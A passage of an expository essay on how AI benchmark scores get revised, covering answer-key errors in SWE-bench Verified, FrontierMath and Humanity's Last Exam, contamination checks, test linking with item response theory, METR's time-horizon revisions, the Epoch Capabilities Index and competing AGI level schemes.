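Sometimes the test itself is flawed. SWE-bench Verified, the coding test whose hidden checks rejected correct work, was a corrected version of SWE-bench, a 2023 test that took its tasks from 12 open-source projects and had many unfair checks. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500.

The remaining flaws became apparent as models improved. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks in its audit. In 35.5% of the tasks, the checks required details that the task description didn't. In another 18.8%, they tested for features that the description didn't mention. One task came from a change to a mathematics library that fixed three bugs. The description covered only one, but the checks tested all three, so models often fixed the bug described and still failed.

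The auditors looked at tasks that o3 tended to fail, so this method can only find errors that make scores too low. Checks that accept bad work are more likely to be in tasks that models pass. OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the recommended replacement, was broader. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of its 731 tasks broken, and software engineers judged 249 broken. The engineers thought the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks was that the checks accepted incomplete fixes, while the agents put that share at 4.1%. A model that had passed all of those tasks with incomplete work would lose between four and nine points under stricter checks.

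OpenAI didn't re-mark either test. The old scores are still on record, with no corrected versions to replace them.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did re-mark its test, FrontierMath, which consists of several hundred difficult mathematics problems. The hardest part, Tier 4, is at research level. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked the flags, Epoch released a second version on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that it addressed errors in 42% of problems. The website Tech Jacks Solutions breaks this down into about 123 problems corrected in Tiers 1 to 3, 12 corrected in Tier 4 and 12 dropped. These make up 42% of the original 350.

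Digital Applied (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old Tier 4 and about 72.5% on the new one, while the ranking of models stayed similar. That gain is about as large as the corrections could produce. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43, and 35% of the original 50 is about 18 problems. If GPT-5.5 had originally failed all seven dropped problems and all twelve corrected ones, then solved all twelve after they were corrected, it would have 30 out of 43, or 70%. The remaining 2.5 points or so could come from luck or from a difference between the two runs that Digital Applied doesn't mention.

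A good part of the apparent rise in Tier 4 scores came from correcting the test, though progress was still very fast. The best score was about 5% when the test came out in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, missing one problem. The two scores come from different versions of the test. If we use GPT-5.5 to connect them, the best models gained about 30 points on the old version, the corrections added about 37, and newer models gained another 25. This split is rough, because the early models would probably have scored somewhat higher on the corrected problems too.

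Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions by specialists in many subjects, had problems on a similar scale. Reviewers confirmed 668 of the questions, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the other 689. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong. The two gains are consistent if about a quarter of the questions had such errors, since a quarter of 35 points is about 9. Many of the other revisions probably had little effect on the scores. The unsettled questions are more than a quarter of the exam, so another round of review could change the scores again.

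### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination means that test questions or their solutions were in a model's training data. It makes scores too high because the model can answer from memory. It can happen by accident when somebody posts the questions online, because companies train models on huge amounts of text from the internet.

OpenAI looked for contamination in SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task. GPT-5 knew the official solution and had 15 turns to draw out what the other model remembered. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's reference number, reproduced details of the description and the exact pattern used in the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 might have given away some answers in its hints, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The results show that all three models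 had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores.

Testers can check whether a model memorized the old questions by writing new ones of the same kind and difficulty, since a model that relied on memory does worse on them. The new questions might be harder, so the testers also need a control, such as a model whose training ended before the old questions came out. Suppose the suspect model scores 85% on the old questions and 70% on the new ones, while the control scores 60% and 57%. The new questions seem to be about 3 points harder, which leaves about 12 points that contamination might explain. Small effects are hard to detect this way. With 200 new questions and a score of 70%, the standard error is about 3 points, so a drop of 4 or 5 points could be chance.

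Test makers can get some of the same benefit by withholding part of a test from the start. This matters for FrontierMath because OpenAI paid for much of it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and can see them and their solutions, except for a holdout set. In Tier 4, it has access to 28 of 48 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see. It solved 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of the others, the opposite of what we would expect if access had helped. Eight solved problems are too few to rule out a modest advantage, and the result isn't evidence about later models.

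Both checks can miss a subtler kind of contamination. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model generate millions of puzzles resembling the public ones, solve them and train on the verified solutions. The model would then do well on secret puzzles of the same type without having seen them, so testing it on new puzzles in that style wouldn't reveal the practice. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anybody intended it. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning used the standard ARC colour for each number, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This is good evidence that ARC puzzles were in the training data, but weak evidence about how much they raised the score. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones.

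### Why corrections cause fewer arguments

Fixing an answer key is the least disputed way to re-rate a model, because it changes neither what the test measures nor the standard a model must meet. A mathematician can show that an answer is wrong without knowing which models gave it, and the corrected key applies to every model. On FrontierMath, the correction also barely changed the ranking of models, so it did little to favour one company over another.

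Which questions auditors check can still bias the score. Suppose a model scores 80 on a 100-question test, but the answer key wrongly rejects five of its correct answers and wrongly accepts five incorrect ones. The errors cancel out, so its true score is also 80. Auditors who review only the 20 questions it failed will find the first five errors, miss the others, and raise its score to 85. The new score is less accurate than the old one, even though each correction is right. A fair audit has to include questions that models got right.

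If the AI model used to find errors in the answer key makes the same mistakes as the models being tested, it may flag correct answers as wrong. Epoch's human review guards against this, but people also make mistakes about research-level mathematics, as the errors in the original answer key show.

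## Putting old and new tests on one scale

Correcting an answer key leaves most of a test intact, so the scores before and after are fairly easy to compare. A new test has different questions, so comparing o3's 53% on ARC-AGI-1 with its 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2 requires an estimate of how much harder the second test is. Making that estimate is called linking.

### Linking two tests

The simplest tool for linking is the Rasch model, the item-response formula with every question equally sharp. It gives the chance of a correct answer as 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is ability and b is difficulty. That chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 95% when it is three units higher.

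Inverting the formula shows that if a test-taker scores p, its ability exceeds the test's difficulty by ln(p/(1 − p)), called the log-odds. o3's log-odds are 0.12 on ARC-AGI-1 and −3.51 on ARC-AGI-2, which gives the difference of about 3.6 units between the tests.

This arithmetic always produces an answer. Whatever two scores o3 had got, some gap in difficulty would reconcile them, so o3's scores alone can't show whether the tests measure the same ability. More test-takers make the assumption checkable, because everyone who takes both tests should imply roughly the same gap. ARC Prize's figures allow the comparison for a few of them:

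| Test-taker | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public o3, medium effort | 53% | 2.9% | 3.6 |
| Public o3, low effort | 41% | 1.9% | 3.6 |
| Search program that won in 2020 | 17% | 1.6% | 2.5 |
| Average person | 64.2% | 60% | 0.2 |

The search program's gap looks smaller than o3's, but its 1.6% score on 120 puzzles is only two solved puzzles, and log-odds change quickly near zero. The gap would have been 2.1 with one more puzzle solved and 3.2 with one fewer. The machines' scores are roughly compatible with a single gap of about three units.

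The human scores don't fit a 3.6-unit increase in difficulty for everybody. With that increase, people who averaged 64.2% on the first test would average about 4.5% on ARC-AGI-2, but they averaged 60%. If the increase is estimated from the human scores instead, o3 should have scored about 49% on ARC-AGI-2. The human figures are rough because they average over people of different abilities and the 64.2% comes from ARC-AGI-1's easier public puzzles. People would probably have scored lower on its harder hidden puzzles, which would make the gap between their scores on the two tests even smaller.

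No single scale of difficulty therefore fits both people and models. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning, which means that a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. Exam boards usually try to find and remove such questions, but ARC Prize selected for them by dropping puzzles that search programs had solved and keeping only those that at least two people could solve.

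Whether ARC-AGI-2 downgraded o3 depends on whether we link the two tests through models or through people. If we link them through models, o3's ability is unchanged and the second test is harder. If we link them through people, the second test is about as hard as the first, and o3 has gone from half a unit below the average person to almost four units below. The model-linked scale is the right one for comparing o3 with other models, while the human-linked scale is the right one for judging the claim, which many people drew from ARC-AGI-1, that o3 was close to human level at unfamiliar puzzles. That claim held only for the kind of puzzle in the first test. ARC-AGI-2 requires something that people had and o3 mostly lacked, and in that sense it partly changed the construct being measured.

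### Human working time as the scale

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, sets the difficulty of each task before any model attempts it, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. It can therefore add a new task to the scale by timing skilled people on it, without needing the same test-taker to attempt both old and new tasks.

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them with the same instructions as the models and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, say each task usually gets about four attempts. For 29% of tasks, METR had too few valid successes and used an expert's estimate of the time instead.

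Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. METR's formula is σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item-response formula again, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. If β is 1, the odds of success are h/t. A model with a two-hour horizon then has odds of four to one (80%) on a 30-minute task, two to one (67%) on a one-hour task and one to two (33%) on a four-hour task.

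Many of the tasks come in families of near-duplicates, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones.

METR fits a separate curve to each model's results, so a new, stronger model can't lower an older one's time horizon. It can lower an older model's rating on a scale that sets the average ability of all models to zero. A model's horizon can still change if METR changes the tasks, the human completion times, the harness or the method of fitting the curve. METR changed all four in the first three months of 2026.

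### Version 1.1

METR made the first three changes together in January 2026, in version 1.1 of the time horizon. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which took the total from 170 to 228. It also revised 53 tasks, usually because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could get credit by a trick. For 26 of those it changed the human time, which would change a model's horizon even if its answers stayed the same. METR also switched from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute.

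These are METR's estimates before and after, in minutes:

| Model | Old estimate | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106, November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

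METR notes that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals. The later GPT-4 is an exception, with a new estimate of 3.6 minutes, just below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. The old intervals are also a lenient test, because they allow for a completely new draw of tasks, while the two versions share most of their tasks.

The harness accounts for little of the change. METR ran o3 under both harnesses on both sets of tasks. On the old tasks, o3's time horizon was 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect. On the new tasks, it was 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect. Changing the harness alone would have lowered o3's horizon or left it about the same, so its rise comes from the revised tasks. GPT-4o also did better on the old tasks under Vivaria, and METR thinks both models were somewhat sensitive to their prompts and tools.

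The weakest models' horizons fell and the stronger models' rose, so no single conversion factor turns old ratings into new ones. One factor would have worked if the new tasks had only been easier relative to their human times, because every horizon would then have risen by about the same percentage. The uneven change matters more for the trend than for any one model, because METR's chart is best known for the time it takes the leading horizon to double. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the leading horizon would reach about 25 hours in a year at the slower rate and about 37 at the faster one.

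METR explains that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, so the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It considers the new suite better and worth the small change in what it measures. That seems right for the current models. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the top of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the rest.

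### Models that nobody can test again

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models on its old chart. It left out some because they were far from the leading edge when they came out and would hardly affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and other models were no longer available to the public. METR ran the new tasks on an early GPT-4 variant and o1-preview, under the old harness, before OpenAI withdrew them.

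A withdrawn model keeps the rating from its last test, even if the test later changes. ARC Prize had the same difficulty with o3-preview, which it never got to run on the full ARC-AGI-2. METR handled the problem by combining old estimates for the three earliest models with new estimates for the rest in a single trend. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, the same as before. This agreement is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the two trends share their earliest points, which lie far from the others and strongly influence the fitted line.

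Converting the old estimates wouldn't work well, because estimates from the two test versions don't differ by a constant factor. It would be better to re-fit a model's horizon from its saved attempts at the unchanged tasks, using the corrected human times. By METR's counts, about 115 of the original 170 tasks kept their definitions, so old attempts at them are still valid data. The missing long tasks would matter little for a weak model, because it would have failed nearly all of them.

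### New ratings from the same answers

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its software had included a penalty on β², a form of regularisation, which is normally used to keep a fit from chasing noise. The penalty flattened every curve, and METR had no good reason for that. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks in the suite, so its curve crosses 50% near the end of the data or beyond it, and flattening the curve moves that crossing to longer tasks. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less, although the models' answers, the marking and the human times had not changed.

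The fitted curve can also lower a model's 50% horizon when its results improve. METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, as we would hope. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which stretches it further into long tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

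METR tried about a dozen other reasonable curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because it had done very well on a few machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR thinks the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter when so few are long.

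The most thorough reworking came in October 2026 from Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a curve that can bend but never fall, shared by all 26 models in their data. They also gave each of the 228 tasks its own difficulty, which human time predicts only approximately.

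The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In this data, tasks that take a person half an hour are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as equal tenfold steps. As with ARC, though to a lesser degree, what is harder for people is not always harder for models.

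Nguyen and Fithian tested their version by fitting it to four-fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. It beat a version of METR's statistical model on all twelve of their measures, with most of the improvement for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of those models' new estimates are outside METR's original confidence intervals. GPT-4 is also in that range, so the drop in its estimate from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes in January probably corresponds to a small difference in ability.

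They also found that when one model attempted the same task repeatedly, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Running one task eight times therefore gives a tester much less information than running eight different tasks.

None of this overturns METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of ability directly, without converting them to human time, and rescaled them to fit METR's axis, the points were almost identical to METR's own. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but their work weakens the case for labeling the axis in minutes and hours, especially below half an hour. They also mention that METR found human time to be a poor guide to AI success when it tried the method on video understanding.

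### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026 the best models had come close to the top of METR's suite, which had no tasks longer than 30 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. In May, METR warned on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its estimates, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

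METR introduced its new tasks in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on the abilities of public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. This falls between the doubling times estimated with version 1.1, which were 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, so results on the new suite seem to continue the old trend. Cotra forecast in January that the horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought this was much too low.

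Version 1.1 relied on some estimated human times, and the new suite relies on them more. According to Faisal, most of its human times are estimates. Measuring them instead would take a lot of specialists' time, since having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would require 3,200 hours. But METR's analysis in March found that only 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true time, while 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of three.

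Random errors of this kind inflate scores at the top of the scale. The longest listed times are disproportionately overestimates, so a model that solves those tasks gets too much credit. METR's rough correction would lower the leading horizons by about 30%, though anything from 0% to 60% is possible. Another error makes horizons too short. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and the people who gave up would presumably have needed longer. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

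Doubling times changed much less, by under 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. An error that makes all the human times too long by the same factor raises every horizon by that factor but doesn't change the growth rate. Only an error that varies with task length can change the trend, as the new tasks in January did. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error that the public data can't rule out, that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and METR would be understating the progress of the strongest models.

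Kinniment and colleagues' suite also includes tasks that call for judgment and have no checkable answer. In one, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and Faisal reports that METR's staff found none of the designs good enough. Results like this can't be placed on the time scale, so the time horizon covers only part of what METR now tests.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

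Epoch AI, which developed FrontierMath, also uses item response theory for its Epoch Capabilities Index. As Nguyen and Fithian explain, the index isn't tied to human time or any other outside measure, which lets Epoch combine many benchmarks of very different kinds. Each model gets one ability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. These values are fitted together to reproduce all the known scores as closely as possible.

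Because model and test parameters are estimated together, a new benchmark can change the rating of a model that never took it. In a simplified example with three models and equal slopes, model A scores 20% on test 1, B scores 50% and C scores 73%. If we fix B's ability at 0, the test's difficulty is 0, C's ability is 1 and A's is −1.4. Then test 2 comes out, and only B and C take it. B scores 50% again, but C scores 95%, which on that test alone would put C about 3 units ahead of B. A least-squares fit to the log-odds from both tests puts C at 2. A model that strong scored only 73% on test 1, so the estimate of that test's difficulty rises to 0.5. A's 20% on test 1 now implies a higher ability, so its rating rises from −1.4 to −0.9.

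The method works for withdrawn models because Epoch needs only their old scores. An old model's index can therefore keep changing for years without anyone running the model again. These changes can improve the estimate, as in the example, where test 2 gave better information about C and therefore about test 1. They can also mislead if the new benchmark measures something else. C might simply be good at whatever test 2 added, and A's index would then rise because of C's unrelated skill.

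IQ test publishers have faced the same problem. They give each new edition to a fresh sample of the population and set that sample's average score to 100. For much of the twentieth century, average performance rose by roughly three points a decade, which is known as the Flynn effect. At that rate, someone who scores 100 against twenty-year-old norms would score about 94 against new ones with the same answers. This difference can have serious consequences where a law or a school uses a fixed cut-off. Publishers estimate the drop by giving the old and new editions to the same people, which is an example of linking through shared test-takers.

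The index covers many models that METR hasn't measured, so some forecasters extend METR's chart by converting a model's index into an estimated time horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 and 9 minutes, so the estimates must have been around nine and six hours.

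Part of this gap probably comes from the conversion. Naam's reconstruction gives the best models on 1 September a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. An 80% horizon is normally much shorter than a 50% one. Opus 4.6, for example, had a 50% horizon of twelve hours and an 80% horizon of a little more than one hour. At a similar ratio, even a 50% horizon of a working week would mean an 80% horizon of about four hours. The index seems to be a poor guide to METR's scale beyond the range where the two overlap.

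The rest of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of work. METR says its tasks are cleaner than real jobs and expects horizons to vary across the economy by several orders of magnitude. An 80% horizon is also sensitive to impossible tasks. If a quarter of a company's requests are too vague to fulfil, no model can reach 80% at any length. METR (2026) made the same point in January about a 99% horizon, which would be zero for every model if 2% of the tasks were broken. Naam is right that a benchmark horizon doesn't carry over to office work, but his ratios don't measure how far off METR's estimates are for the tasks they cover.

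In November, Hong of Epoch tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's daily work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. The index ranks models against one another and has no human baseline, so even the highest score can't show whether a model is good enough for the job.

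## Revised definitions of AGI and its levels

Level schemes tie names such as "competent" or "expert" to a standard of performance, usually a human one. The Epoch index has no such standard. A model's level depends as much on the standard's wording as on the test results, so the people who run a scheme can move a model up or down by editing the wording, without testing the model again.

### Reclassifying a model without a new test

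Suppose a scheme calls a model "competent" if it beats the median person on at least 80% of 50 tasks, and one model does so on 42 of them, or 84%. If the scheme's makers raise the required share to 90%, the model loses its "competent" rating even though its results haven't changed.

They could instead keep the 80% threshold and widen the range of tasks. Suppose they add ten that involve sound or video, which this model can't process. It would fail all ten, and its share would drop to 42 out of 60, or 70%. The longer list may well be better, since general ability arguably includes hearing and seeing, but the model's abilities haven't changed.

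A change in the comparison group is easy to miss, but it can change a model's level. Suppose a model scores 70 on a legal reasoning exam. Adults in general average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and practising lawyers average 75 with a standard deviation of 8. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the model beats about 84% of adults but only about 27% of lawyers. If "competent" requires the 50th percentile of "people", the model passes when "people" means adults in general and fails when it means practising lawyers.

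### DeepMind's Levels of AGI

One of the most cited level schemes comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, rate a system on performance and, separately, on generality. A narrow system does one task or a limited set of them. A general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The first version of the scheme had these levels:

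| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | crowdsourced human work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2 | none yet |
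| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet |

Morris and colleagues estimated these placements themselves and proposed no benchmark for checking them. For example, they rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users can't write prompts that get the best out of it.

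Level 1, "Emerging", compares a system with unskilled people, while the higher levels compare it with people who have the skill. A general model can therefore improve from slightly better than a novice to almost as good as the median professional without leaving Level 1. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, still placed the systems of around 2024 at that level. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the two also criticised the scheme for treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five degrees of generality based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

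Morris and colleagues deliberately left open what share of tasks a system must pass to reach a general level. They expected it to be very high but probably below 100%. A model that matched the median skilled adult on 85% of tasks would be "Competent AGI" if the share were 80% and "Emerging AGI" if it were 90%, so the rating depends on a number that whoever applies the scheme has to choose. They also wanted testers to keep adding tasks, so the range can grow after a model has passed. To deny a system a level, by contrast, a tester only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't. ARC Prize's definition of AGI has the same asymmetry.

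People who disagree about whether a model is AGI may agree about what it can do, and the levels help sort out such disagreements. Morris and colleagues placed several rival definitions on the scale. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig's 2023 argument that AGI already existed corresponds roughly to the Emerging level. The earlier definition by Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder and co-author of the paper, corresponds to Competent, and the OpenAI charter's definition corresponds to Virtuoso.

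The paper went through five versions between November 2023 and September 2025. A later version added Google's Gemini, released after the first version, to the Emerging systems. The fifth changed the title to *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* and renamed Level 4, AlphaGo's level, from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". The version note mentions no other changes, so the standard for that level apparently stayed the same.

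### From levels to profiles

DeepMind made a larger change in March 2026 with its next framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Morris and Legg co-wrote. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

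Testers would give an AI system and a large sample of people the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, then calculate what percentage of the people the system beats on each faculty. The result would be a profile of ten percentiles, with no named level or pass mark. Burnell and colleagues concede that good tests don't yet exist for several faculties, including learning and attention.

They also changed the comparison group, from adults who have a skill to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This can greatly change a model's percentile. Suppose 5% of the sample can program, and a model programs better than a fifth of those people. Under the 2023 scheme it rates below Competent, because it is worse than the median programmer. Against the new sample, it beats the 95% who can't program and a fifth of the rest, which puts it at the 96th percentile.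 The effect should be much smaller for the faculties that Burnell and colleagues want to test, since nearly every adult has practice at paying attention and remembering things.

One of Burnell and colleagues' illustrative profiles is a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties. Few people would match this profile, even though it sounds like an average person. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Abilities tend to be correlated, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, only one person in eleven would be. They don't call such a system AGI, and doing so would set a standard that most people fail.

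The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes Legg's three-point scale. Minimal AGI, his name for the lower bar, is an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including inventing new scientific theories, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. Superintelligence comes after that.

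In 2023 Legg had given the same odds and year for "AGI", without the word "minimal", and traced the forecast back to 2011, as IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* reported. The newer term is probably a more precise name for the old standard rather than a lower standard that let Legg keep the date, because Morris and colleagues had already put Legg's earlier definition at the Competent level, which is close to what "minimal AGI" describes.

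The new adjective leaves plain "AGI" free to mean something more demanding. The DeepMind Institute, an essay platform that Legg helps direct, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). Legg said at its launch in September 2026 that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. Demis Hassabis, the other co-founder among its directors, has proposed an "Einstein Test" that hardly any human could pass. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that it would check whether a system that knew only the physics of 1911 could work out general relativity. Legg and Hassabis each forecast a milestone a few years away, but they mean different milestones.

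### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI's scheme ranks systems by the kind of work they do. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company had shown its staff five levels: chatbots, which hold conversations; reasoners, which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools; agents, which can act for a user over several days; innovators, which can help with invention; and organizations, which can do the work of an organization. Executives told staff that OpenAI was at the first level and close to the second. That September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the new o1 model had reached the second.

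The scheme has no published tests or cut-offs, and only the reasoner level has a named comparison group, so outsiders can't check a placement. The order of the levels is also doubtful. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. An internal model had found the proof, which is surely work at the innovator level. Two months later none of the six models in Hong's tests met Epoch's standard for an employee. These were different models, but the comparison suggests that an AI can invent things before it is a dependable agent, in which case a single level can't describe it.

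Altman said in late 2024 that asking whether a system is AGI had become too coarse a question and that OpenAI preferred levels. In August 2025 he called AGI "not a super useful term". He did not withdraw the charter's definition in either remark.

### AGI as a percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human intelligence test results. The abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. On tests adapted from human ones, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

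A percentage shows progress between a "no" and a "yes". GPT-4 and GPT-5 could easily share the Emerging level under the 2023 DeepMind scheme, but here they are 30 points apart. Because the definition requires a match in versatility as well as proficiency, only 100% is a clear "yes". GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so further gains there would not raise its score, but it scored zero for storing long-term memories. A model could in principle reach 90% and still be unable to learn a new colleague's name, so treating 90% as "nearly AGI" changes the criterion.

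The total also depends on the equal weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose to reward breadth. With the same answers, GPT-5 would score about 51% if memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80%, and about 63% if memory storage were left out and the rest rescaled.

### Moving the word closer and further away

In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. The society, which represents AGI researchers, compared Astra's results with tests proposed over several decades. Without a stated criterion, however, results such as Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating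 a computer, can't confirm or refute either claim.

Several definitions would support the claim. Burnell and colleagues quote one from a 2007 book that requires some self-understanding and the ability to solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones, but doesn't mention human level. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, finds that AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions. Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, told Musser that the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. That position predates Astra by three years, and its supporters can also argue that others raised the bar for AGI after models had met it. Brockman's remark is much harder to reconcile with the OpenAI charter, which defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. That work should include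 the everyday research tasks on which the six models Epoch tested fell short, though those tasks come from only one workplace.

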